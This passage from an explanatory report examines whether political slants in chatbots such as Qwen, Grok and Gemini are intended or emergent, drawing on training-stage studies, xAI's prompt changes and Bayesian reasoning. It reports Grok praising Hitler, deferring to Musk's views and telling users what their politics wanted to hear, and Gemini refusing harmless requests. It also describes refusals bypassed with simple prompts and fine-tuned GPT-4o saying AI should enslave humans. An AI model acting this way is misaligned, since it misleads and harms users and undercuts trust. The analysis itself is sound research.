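Qwen's preference held up in several checks. Instructing it to answer as neutrally as possible reduced the preference by 56% on one question and 36% on the other. When the researchers replaced the real countries with invented ones, Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest (+0.88) and the English-sounding Bretherland lowest (−1.03). Mistral's chat model rated Bretherland highest. Nobody has written about Zhaodong's foreign policy, so the models can't have been repeating what they had read about it.

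But the preference was much weaker when Qwen had to explain its reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing. Its score then fell to +0.84, or odds of about 2.3 to 1. People who ask a chatbot about a border dispute usually get an explanation, so the lower figure is probably closer to what they see.

### Why another study found the lean in base models

Ceron and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They asked models to respond to 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, on subjects such as free childcare. They collected 30 answers to each of 72 versions of every statement, then combined the results into stances on eight policy issues. The OLMo 3 base model already leaned the same way as the later models, for instance towards a larger welfare state and against restricting migration. Post-training mostly strengthened these stances without reversing them.

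The correlation between training text and model stances was also already high in the OLMo 3 base model, at 0.91 or 0.92 (depending on the text collection). It was 0.96 after fine-tuning and 0.93 after preference training. Each figure is based on only eight policy issues. The collections used at different stages also took the same side on every issue, so a model's stances would probably match several of them about equally well. The correlations are therefore weak evidence about which stage's text mattered most.

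The studies disagree partly about how weak a lean can be and still count. Ceron and colleagues describe the base models' signal as rather weak, and the OLMo 3 base model had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight issues. Bladon and Bent also measured small leans in most of their base models but called them near-neutral. In both studies the lean usually grew during post-training.

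The topics differ too. Web text contains many arguments about welfare and migration, so a base model can absorb a stance on them directly. It contains far less about which of two countries was right in an invented airspace incident. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that two Qwen 3 base models already did better on contested questions when the evidence favoured government intervention. Alibaba's base models may therefore be neutral about China but tilted on economics, although the two studies tested different generations of Qwen.

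The form of the test may matter even more, because base models have not learned to answer questions. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), an OLMo base model answered "no" to all 1,222 political questions. The direction of its measured lean would therefore depend on whether "no" was more often the left-wing or the right-wing answer on the questionnaire.

In the same study, the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model put the probability of "yes" at 55% on average, with a standard deviation of only 9 points across questions. The chat version averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 41, so it usually gave one answer a high probability. Post-training can therefore make a slight lean look large just by making the model more certain of its answers. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, though they think Qwen's result favours a real change.

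With open-ended prompts, post-training can appear to remove a lean. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) had the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B complete 84 sentences. The base model wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people". The chat model wrote balanced summaries of both subjects. Tam argues that the left lean in other studies may come from questionnaires that force a model to choose. That can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.5 mostly preferred left-leaning policies in the replication of the Washington Post's test even without format constraints.

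Tam also compared the two models' internal activity, using a pattern that separates Republican from Democratic tweets in the chat model. Scores along this pattern for the 84 openings varied more than four times as widely in the base model as in the chat model. When Tam artificially strengthened particular partisan features, the base model's text became partisan while the chat model's stayed balanced. In earlier work, though, strengthening the whole pattern did make the chat model's text more partisan. Post-training seems to have taught this model to keep partisan material out of its answers without erasing it. A base model's lean may therefore remain in the chat model even when a test no longer detects it.

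Other developers' post-training also makes models answer neutrally more often. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) found that the share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% in Google's Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% in Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% in Qwen. An auditor who discards neutral answers will miss this change. An investigator comparing training stages should therefore use at least one forced-choice test and one open-ended test, and be wary of any shift that appears in only one.

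### What checkpoints show about later training

Comparing a base model with its chat version doesn't reveal which part of post-training caused a change. To find out, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models themselves for *Value Drifts* (2025) and saved checkpoints along the way. They asked the checkpoints 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to sort the answers into support, neutral and oppose.

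Fine-tuning on example answers set the models' stances, often very early, and the result depended on which public dataset the team used. On immigration, training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its probability of taking a neutral stance by 0.38. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, raised its probability of a supportive stance by 0.15 and hardly changed its probability of a neutral one. The researchers estimated that 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and that 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

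Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, and neither has a political purpose. An engineer who preferred Alpaca because it was smaller or tidier would have made a model more favourable to immigration without thinking about immigration. This is some of the clearest evidence that a lean can arise in post-training without anyone choosing it.

Preference training on two popular datasets then changed the stances very little. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in those datasets usually expressed much the same values and differed mainly in style. Next, they built pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53. If a released model's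 lean jumps at this stage, the preference pairs probably differed in politics, or in something closely associated with it.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) supports the idea that the data matter more than the stage. The study tested two versions of OLMo for a bias towards harmless options. In the Instruct version, the bias was flat through fine-tuning and jumped at DPO. The Think version went through the same stages but never acquired the bias. The preference data ranked chat answers for Instruct and the quality of reasoning for Think. Attributing a lean to preference training is therefore an incomplete explanation until someone has examined the preference pairs.

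Small political imbalances in the data can also grow. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers. They built training sets in which the share of Democratic answers ranged from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, and did the same for groups defined by education and religion. They then trained three base models on these sets, using five sequences of training methods.

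Every sequence amplified the imbalance on questions the training covered. For instance, if 70% of the examples gave the Democratic answer, the model would side with Democrats more than 70% of the time. The lean also spread, more weakly, to questions the training did not cover. Asking the models to reason before they answered reduced the amplification but did not stop them from learning the lean. A similar process could turn the small but lopsided political content of OLMo 3's fine-tuning data into a noticeable lean.

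Liu and colleagues also tried to remove a lean they had created. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set restored equal treatment. DPO on a balanced set changed the models little, and strongly partisan models needed a clear majority of examples from the other side. A developer might therefore discover a lean, retrain on carefully balanced preferences and still release a slanted model. An investigator who learned only that the company knew about the lean and that the lean persisted could easily mistake the failed correction for approval.

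Subtracting one stage's score from the next doesn't isolate the later stage's effect. In the same experiments, applying the methods in a different order changed the result, because each stage builds on the model the previous one produced. In the invented audit, preference training added seven points, but it might have added two after different fine-tuning. To isolate a stage's effect, a developer has to run it from several starting points, as Liu's team did. A single series of published checkpoints shows when the lean grew but not what that stage would have done on its own.

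In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 checkpoints for social biases, such as associating a nationality with laziness. In a small OLMo 2 model, these biases appeared within the first 7% of pretraining and stayed mostly stable through every later stage. Stereotypes are not political slant, but the contrast with Qwen's attitude to China is another sign that different leans can arise at different stages.

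Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 recipes for pretraining data, and the effects would have been hard to predict. On one test of stereotypes, keeping only the top tenth of documents by a quality score raised the bias by 3.70 percentage points in one collection and lowered it by 1.85 in another. Removing Reddit raised racial bias on one test and lowered it on another. If political slant responds as erratically, a developer who chose a filter to improve data quality could plausibly say it did not foresee the political effect.

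### What one stage inherits from another

A lean that appears in post-training may have started in pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. The same developer had trained two of them, one built on each, on the same human preferences. When they scored one-word answers to a question asking for the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based model gave its highest score to variants of "Freedom", while the Gemma-based model preferred "Love".

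Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the pretrained models. They reproduced it in their own training runs, which used identical preference data and settings, and found it durable. A company that uses such a reward model passes on values from another model's pretraining, but anyone comparing training stages would attribute those values to post-training. This might have happened with the truthfulness models in the study by Fulay and colleagues. Their base models came from the Pythia family, whose pretraining text leaned further left than any other collection that Ceron and colleagues sampled.

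Post-training can also influence the pretraining of later models. According to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), Alibaba used earlier Qwen chat models to filter and balance the pretraining text for Qwen 2.5, and to write some of it. The base model in the clearest of the seven comparisons therefore already reflected earlier post-training. It still scored close to zero on China, so if the earlier chat models favoured China, little of that preference showed up in this test.

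Some post-training material comes from another company's models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists the sources of OLMo 3's example answers, which include OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and DeepSeek-R1. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on another model's answers picked up that model's political preferences, even when none of the training questions asked for an opinion. If one developer deliberately tilted its model and another trained on that model's answers, the same lean would be intended in the first product and emergent in the second.

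### From "post-training" to "intended"

Bladon and Bent do not claim to have found intent. They write that training for helpfulness, harmlessness or sensible refusals can change a model's view of countries as a side effect, and that their data cannot distinguish this from a deliberate aim. Their title, *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, suggests a stronger conclusion than their evidence supports. The people who chose the post-training data may have done so for reasons unrelated to China.

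Researchers have produced or found leans at both stages, with and without meaning to.

| Where the lean arose | Somebody chose it | Nobody appears to have chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Feng and colleagues trained models on partisan text to shift their politics | Ceron and colleagues found a left lean in general web collections and matching stances in most base models |
| Post-training | Rozado fine-tuned models towards chosen political positions with modest amounts of data | Fulay and colleagues trained reward models for truthfulness and got a left lean |

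The fact that a lean came from the pretraining data is therefore weak evidence that it was unintended. A developer could remove conservative news sites from its pretraining text because an executive disliked their politics. The base model would lean left, and if later training did not change that, a comparison of stages would show that the post-training team did not cause the lean. But the instruction to remove the sites would be as explicit as the rule at Johnson Controls. If the developer had removed the same sites because they were full of duplicated pages, the lean could be just as large but would be unintended.

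Six of seven models moved towards their maker's side, but that could happen with or without intent. A company may want to please its government or its customers. It may also hire local raters who, without being asked to, find answers that flatter their own country more reasonable. A developer's nationality does not determine the outcome, since the four Chinese companies' models ended up in four different places and 01.AI's moved away from its maker's side. Something in Alibaba's own post-training probably made the difference, but the test can't show whether it was a policy on China.

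The kinds of dispute in which Qwen favoured China don't show whether the preference was intended either. It was about as strong in disputes over trade or espionage (+3.09) as in more political ones such as sovereignty (+3.10). An instruction covering a few sensitive subjects would be more likely to produce an effect concentrated in those subjects, though the effects of narrow training sometimes spread unexpectedly. The scenarios also left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Hong Kong, where a deliberate policy would be easiest to detect.

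The stage alone can prove little about intent, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an investigator starts by putting the chance that a lean was deliberate at 10%, and assumes that 90% of deliberate leans and 60% of accidental ones arise in post-training. Of 1,000 leans, 90 deliberate and 540 accidental ones would then arise in post-training. Finding that a lean arose there would raise the chance that it was deliberate only to about 14%. Finding it already in the base model would lower the chance to about 3%, provided that developers seldom tilt their pretraining text on purpose.

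These percentages are invented, but the reasoning holds for other values. The stage at which a lean appears is strong evidence of intent only if accidental leans rarely arise at that stage. The experiments with Alpaca, truthfulness data and unbalanced opinions suggest that accidental leans arise easily in post-training.

The developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the chatbots most people use, do not publish the base models behind them, so only those companies can compare the stages of training.

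## What do known interventions by developers reveal?

Outsiders sometimes learn what a developer did to its chatbot. xAI has published many of Grok's instructions. Google has explained an adjustment to its Gemini chatbot that went wrong, and China's government has written its political demands on AI companies into law. Checking whether a known intervention caused a slant is easier than starting from a slant and searching for its cause.

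### Changes to Grok's prompt in 2025

X users can ask Grok questions in public, and a system prompt shapes its replies. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes several occasions in 2025 when xAI or one of its employees changed that prompt. The table also includes a test result from The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* and xAI's account of the worst episode, from Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

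| Date in 2025 | Change to the prompt | What Grok then did | Company's or Musk's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | An instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation | Avoided naming Musk when users asked who spread the most misinformation on X | An employee thought it would help, and Musk was not involved |
| 14 May | An instruction to give a specific response on a political topic | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes | An "unauthorized modification" |
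| 6 July | Instructions to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims | Associated the left with more violent incidents since 2016 | Musk had promised to stop Grok "parroting legacy media" |
| 7 July | An update that brought back old instructions | Praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks | The update restored the old lines unexpectedly |

The February and May instructions are direct evidence of intent, because somebody told the model what to leave out or what to say. It is less clear whose intent it was. xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin blamed the February change on a former OpenAI employee who had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. After the May episode, xAI said the change had violated its guidelines and core values, according to The Decoder (2025). If both accounts are true, these employees resemble the supervisors in Staub's case, who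 intended a result that their employer's leaders did not. But both changes suited Musk, who had promoted the "white genocide" claim, and it is harder to accept that employees acted without approval when it reportedly happened twice within three months.

xAI then promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. This makes later changes better evidence about the company, since a line that passes review is no longer one employee's secret.

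The 6 July instructions name no party. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, notes that the previous version had only warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authorities or media, and that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes. The sequence of events suggests that he was. In June, Grok said that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support, and Musk promised to fix the answer. A court following Arlington Heights would take this seriously, because Musk had complained about the kind of answer that the new instructions changed.

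Brookings describes an even quicker change. In July Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the response "idiotic" and said he would fix it in the morning. The next day a new version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates". This is strong evidence that Musk intended to change that answer. Brookings thinks fine-tuning probably explains the change, but adding a line to a prompt overnight is much easier than fine-tuning.

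### Rerunning old prompts and removing them

Live answers from before and after a change are hard to compare, and here xAI also replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July. The New York Times avoided much of this difficulty by sending Grok the same 41 political questions through the developer interface, each time with a system prompt that xAI had used on a known date. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose with the May prompt but named the left with the 6 July prompt.

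According to the newspaper passage quoted by FlowingData (2025), xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right by 11 July, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. If the split was 22 to 14, for example, it would be only 1.3 standard deviations from even, too little to show a rightward shift on politics in general. The division by topic is more informative because it suggests that the instructions affected some subjects much more than others.

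Rerunning old prompts rules out changes in the news and in users' wording as explanations. It completely isolates the prompt's effect only if the same underlying model gives all the answers, and it can't show why somebody wrote a particular line of the prompt.

The Times also tested Unprompted Grok, a version for businesses that runs without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and similar to ChatGPT's or Gemini's, so training alone doesn't explain the public version's extra lean. The Decoder concludes that the lean resulted from deliberate editorial choices, which is fair in this case because Musk had said which answers he disliked. The same conclusion wouldn't hold for every prompt. The Washington Post's 30-word limit was also deliberate, and it made answers more one-sided even though it didn't mention politics.

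A comparison between prompts also needs a baseline. In one experiment, *Don't Change My View* (2025), a method for detecting ideological steering, treated xAI's deployed prompt for Grok 4 as neutral. But the paper shows that this prompt already contained a political instruction, which allowed Grok to ignore a format that a user imposed on a political question and to pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". Comparing other prompts with this one could reveal a further change, but not a slant that the deployed prompt had already caused.

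### The lines behind "MechaHitler"

xAI released another update late on 7 July, and the next day Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Many observers blamed the line about politically incorrect claims, which xAI had just added. The timing fitted that explanation, but it fitted the new update equally well. A before-and-after comparison can't separate two changes made so close together.

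xAI's engineers tried to separate them by ablation, which means removing or altering parts of a system to see which ones matter. They blamed three old lines that the update had restored. One told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

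If xAI is right, most of the wording that produced Nazi propaganda had nothing to do with politics. The company had a reason to prefer this explanation, since it could then blame discarded code rather than a line that its owner wanted. Musk's remark on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" is at least consistent with xAI's explanation. An outsider would want to know how often the antisemitic replies appeared with and without each line, and whether the new "politically incorrect" line made them worse. Even if xAI restored the old lines by accident, somebody had written them on purpose, so the company may once have intended Grok to offend the politically correct.

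### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

Users soon noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before answering. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reports in *Grok* that he asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and requested a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". The Decoder reports that Grok ran similar searches for questions about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not for one about the best type of mango.

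Willison thought this probably wasn't the result of an instruction, although Grok looked up the owner's views only on contested subjects, which suggests one. Grok readily repeated its system prompt, which contained nothing about Musk's views and allowed Grok to reveal its instructions to users who asked. The instructions for its search tool did not mention Musk either. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, Grok searched more widely and produced a long comparison of both sides' arguments. Another user saw it search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine".

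Willison guessed that Grok searched for Musk's opinions when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave much the same explanation four days later. It also added a line to Grok's prompt requiring independent analysis rather than reliance on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. The explanation was convenient for xAI, but Willison had already reached his independently.

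His evidence makes a written instruction unlikely, although a model can repeat its prompt incompletely. The evidence doesn't rule out training as the cause. xAI might have rewarded answers that agreed with Musk, or Grok might have learned from ordinary text that employees defer to owners. A model that can look up its owner's opinions, or learn them from training text, may match them without anyone asking it to. This weakens an inference The Decoder drew from the Washington Post's test, in which Grok 4.3 gave only right-leaning arguments on trans rights. The Decoder inferred a deliberate intervention because the response matched Musk's public position.

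### Chatbots that missed their makers' target

In a post on 12 July 2025, which Maginative reproduces, Musk wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both a "woke" chatbot and "MechaHitler". He said he had spent several hours on Grok's system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The post is direct evidence that the person with the most authority over Grok's politics tried to change them, and in it he admits that the attempt had not worked.

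Tests support the admission. Brookings found that Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test since 2024, but a Pew Research Center quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal". Andrew Hall and other researchers asked ten thousand Americans to rate chatbots' answers. Hall writes in Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture* that the raters judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. Grok also leaned left in the Washington Post's test a year later. The Decoder suggests that xAI trained Grok on the same data as its rivals, or even on their outputs.

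Gab's conservative chatbot, Arya, gave conflicting results. It was the most conservative model in Brookings' tests, rating Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20. But in the Washington Post's test, it gave only left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as it gave only right-leaning ones. The two tests probably used different versions of Arya, but Gab may also have taught the model which option to choose on a questionnaire without changing how it argues in its own words. When Brookings repeated its questions, Arya's response varied on 42.5% of them, and it sometimes scrambled the words of the answer it was choosing.

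Truth Search, the chatbot of Trump's social network Truth Social, relies on the AI search engine Perplexity. It cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, yet its answers to Pew's quiz placed it on the "outsider left". Someone had apparently chosen the sources for their politics, but the answers did not lean the same way.

A left lean in any of these products is probably emergent, since their developers wanted the opposite. An investigator who looked only at the test scores would miss the developers' attempts to move the products to the right.

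### Grok in 2026

xAI kept releasing new versions of Grok, and two of them treated users differently. Joan Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, had scripted users reveal their politics in small talk, ask about abortion and press twice for a direct answer. There were 50 conversations for each political identity, and another model scored the answers from 0 (most opposed to abortion) to 10.

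When Grok 3 took a position in February 2026, it agreed with whoever was asking. On a scale where 5 is neutral, its answers averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. In July, Grok 4.3 gave strong liberals roughly centrist answers, averaging between 3.9 and 4.7 at different points in the conversation, but its answers to strong conservatives still averaged 0.83. Both versions often refused. Counting every refusal as a 5 gives overall averages of 5.10 and 4.72, so an auditor who compared only those averages would have found almost no change.

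The script and the grader stayed the same, so the difference can't come from the questions or the scoring, but it could come from anything xAI altered between the two versions. Timoneda writes that xAI's intent is "not observable from the outside", although the change fits Musk's public statements. Outsiders can't investigate much further because Grok 3 is no longer available to query.

In Convovo's test before the midterm elections, Grok 4.7 mostly recommended Republicans and GPT-6.1 Sol mostly recommended Democrats. The researchers could vary the test's conditions. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *AI也有政黨傾向？* that they asked each model about 479 races, three times per race. The published shares of 92% and 97% count only answers that chose a major-party candidate. Of all 1,437 answers from each model, Grok named a Republican in 66% and GPT named a Democrat in 75%.

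Convovo then switched off internet search and gave the models the candidates' names and parties. Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. In an earlier sample of 30 races, which Bot Mutiny describes, GPT picked the Democrat 24 times and the Republican once. Convovo's Tapan Parikh concluded that GPT's lean was "in the weights", meaning the model itself, while Grok's came from its searches. The sample shows that GPT doesn't need search to lean left. Grok's result is more ambiguous because the test changed both the search setting and the information about candidates. Grok also made too few choices (three in the sample of 30, all Democrats) to show much about whether its lean had gone.

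Every request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens, or small pieces of text, that the researchers had not written and could neither see nor remove. Parikh called them potentially "hidden instructions", but they might equally be routine directions for using the search tool. An auditor who leaves the system prompt blank therefore can't assume that the model receives no instructions.

The consumer apps refused to recommend anyone. Comparing them with the developer interface can show that a difference comes from something the company adds around the model, such as a system prompt or a filter, but not which addition caused it or why. It also doesn't show that the app has removed the lean. Parikh later got past the refusals with simple prompts and received recommendations that largely matched his earlier results. Both companies probably chose the policy of not endorsing candidates, but the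 underlying preference may be unintended.

xAI's model also writes an encyclopedia, Grokipedia, which launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares its account of an Ohio abortion law with Wikipedia's. Grokipedia introduces the governor who signed it as "a longstanding pro-life advocate", while Wikipedia simply reports the signing. One sentence is weak evidence of slant, and the description may be accurate. But other AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026. If xAI did tilt it deliberately, some of that slant could reach products whose developers know nothing about it.

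### Gemini's historical images

In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of America's Founding Fathers, nineteenth-century senators and Nazi soldiers with historically implausible mixtures of races. Some users also complained that it refused to draw white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained in a blog post that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range made no sense. He wrote that the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

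Training data would have been a poor explanation even without this admission. Portraits of the Founding Fathers show white men, so a model that imitated them would have drawn white men. Output that contradicts nearly all the relevant training material suggests that somebody intervened, though it doesn't show what they intended.

Google deliberately varied race in its pictures, and by the reasoning in Johnson Controls, its good motive does not make that choice accidental. But it's hard to see why anyone at the company would have wanted pictures of racially diverse Nazis, which helped no political side and embarrassed Google. Those pictures are better evidence of a broad rule that nobody had tested on historical subjects. Critics could still argue that the rule itself reflected a political project, and the pictures don't show whether it did.

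The refusals are harder to explain. They could have come from the general caution that Raghavan described or from the same diversity tuning. Google could test this by running matched requests for people of different races with the tuning switched off. If the gap in refusals remained, the tuning would not be its cause. No outsider could run that test. Raghavan, like xAI, was also explaining a public embarrassment.

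### China's legal duty to uphold state values

The Chinese government sets a political aim for the country's AI developers. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by the social scientists Pan and Xu, describes rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asia, reports that 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025.

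This is clearer evidence of purpose than most of the record on Grok. A company may comply only to stay in business, but it still chooses to restrict answers because of their political content. The rules also affect training data. During an enforcement campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using "questionable data sources".

The law doesn't show how much of a model's behaviour results from compliance. To investigate that, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, usually in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

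Chinese models may instead have learned to avoid these subjects from text that the state had already censored. Pan and Xu reasoned that this should affect answers to Chinese prompts much more than answers to English ones. Models did refuse more often in Chinese, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The language of the prompt is therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference between the two groups of models. The comparison is weaker evidence against the influence of censored training text, because a model can carry what it learned in one language into another.

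Pan and Xu also tested 30 less sensitive questions, where the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller. If the Chinese models were simply less capable, or their customers preferred shorter and more cautious answers, the gap should have been about as large there. But this comparison doesn't rule out censored training text either, since a censored web would lack information on the same sensitive subjects. The form of the answers gives some evidence about the cause. A model that lacks information is more likely to invent an answer, and one Chinese model did call the imprisoned dissident Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist. A model that instead apologises and says it can provide only "objective information" has more likely learned to refuse.

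The tested version of ChatGLM came out before the rules took effect and refused far less than the other Chinese models, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. However, ChatGLM also had academic origins, which might explain the difference. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that regulation caused the censorship.

The legal duty makes it more likely that Alibaba deliberately gave Qwen its preference for China, which Bladon and Bent traced to post-training. If the law justifies starting the earlier calculation from a 50% chance of a deliberate lean instead of 10%, the estimated probability that the lean was deliberate rises from 14% to 60%. But the law can't be the whole explanation, because 01.AI had the same duty and its Yi model moved slightly against China.

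Chinese censorship can also affect models whose developers never agreed to it. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* used a classifier that distinguished sanitised from unsanitised text with 91% accuracy, and found signs of censorship in every model it tested. Research into Chinese propaganda in training data, reported by Fortune (2026), found no evidence that Beijing had deliberately manipulated OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. An American model might avoid a subject only because it learned from pages that Chinese officials had censored years earlier.

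## Why can outputs alone not settle intent, and what records could?

Much of what outsiders know about Grok's politics comes from its published prompts, its owner's posts and its maker's explanations. For most chatbots, outsiders have only the answers. Two companies could give their raters the same guideline, to prefer whichever answer offers more evidence, for different reasons. One company's manager knows that the training text contains more evidence for Democratic health care policies and wants the model to make that case more fully. The other company's manager wrote the guideline because users like detailed answers. If everything else about the training is the same, including the random numbers, the companies end up with identical models. Both models write three paragraphs for the Democratic policy and a few bullet points for the Republican one. The first company's slant is intended and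 the second's is emergent, but no number of prompts could show which is which.

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) defines this problem formally while asking whether tests can verify a model's underlying goals. Two hypotheses are behaviourally equivalent under a test if they give every possible set of results, D, the same probability. The test can verify a hypothesis only if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it. For the two companies, P(D | intended) = P(D | unintended) whatever the auditor asks, so the test can verify neither hypothesis. A copy of each model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would not help either, because the weights are also identical.

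Collecting more of the same data does not solve this kind of problem, though changing the inputs sometimes does. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes networks that recognise handwritten digits, some by shape and some by ink colour. Nobody can tell the two kinds apart on the original images, but the researchers could with an average of about 14 edits per image. A paired-prompt audit makes a similar edit by changing only the party in a request, which can show that the party affects the answer. But the two companies differ only in their managers' reasons, so their models respond identically to every edit and the audit can't tell them apart.

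Economists who study discrimination have the same difficulty. An employer who calls Emily but not Lakisha may dislike Black applicants or believe, rightly or wrongly, that they are less productive. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) call the set of preferences and beliefs that would produce the same gap an "isodiscrimination curve". With enough data, a study using matched CVs can identify the curve, but not which combination on it describes the employer. The team reviewed discrimination research in ten economics journals from 1990 to 2018 and found that fewer than 7% of the papers allowed for mistaken beliefs in their analysis.

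### How far a measured lean should change an investigator's mind

Intended and accidental slants would usually produce somewhat different answers, so outputs provide some evidence of intent. Suppose an investigator starts with a 20% probability that a developer intended a left slant. They would expect to find a left lean in 95% of cases where the developer intended one, and in 80% of cases where it did not, because most chatbots lean left anyway. By Bayes' rule, finding a left lean raises the probability of intent from 20% to only about 23%.

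Out of 1,000 developers like this one, 200 would have intended a left slant, and 190 of their models would lean left. Of the other 800 developers' models, 640 would also lean left. If an audit finds a left lean, the probability that the developer intended it is therefore 190 ÷ 830, or about 23%, up from 20% before the audit.

An internal document can be far more informative. In the table, an explicit instruction to favour Democrats appears in 60% of the intended cases and 3% of the unintended ones, so such an instruction is 20 times as likely if the developer intended the slant. The 3% allows for instructions that staff ignored or that had no effect. All these figures are invented.

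| What the investigator finds | Likelihood if the slant was intended | Likelihood if it was not | Probability of intent, up or down from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A left lean | 95% | 80% | 23% |
| No left lean | 5% | 20% | 6% |
| An instruction to favour Democrats | 60% | 3% | 83% |
| No such instruction after a full search | 40% | 97% | 9% |

The last row applies only if the investigator could search everything. If the developer chose which files to hand over, finding no instruction is much weaker evidence that none existed.

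A larger audit would make the investigator surer that the model leans left, but it would not raise the 23% probability that the lean was intended, because an audit detects accidental and intended leans alike. Even if every developer that wanted a left lean got one, that probability would reach only 24%. Treating ten audits of the same model as independent evidence would also be a mistake. Repeating the calculation for each audit would raise the probability to 58%, although all ten had measured the same lean.

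An unusual lean is stronger evidence of intent than a common one because it is less likely to arise by accident. Suppose an investigator starts with a 20% probability that a developer intended a right slant. Developers who want one often miss, as xAI and Gab did, so the investigator expects only half of the models intended to lean right to do so. If just 5% of models without that intent lean right, finding a right lean raises the probability of intent to 71%. Similarly, Grok's remarks about "white genocide" in replies about baseball looked like the result of an instruction even before xAI admitted to one, because few models would have raised the subject by accident.

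How strongly an unusual lean suggests intent therefore depends on how often training produces unusual results by accident. If training accidentally produced a right lean in 20% of models instead of 5%, finding a right lean would raise the probability of intent only to 38%. Recent experiments suggest that training has more strange side effects than most people would guess.

### Narrow training that shifts unrelated views

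In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did so on these questions, and for the newer GPT-4.1 the rate after training was about 50%. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

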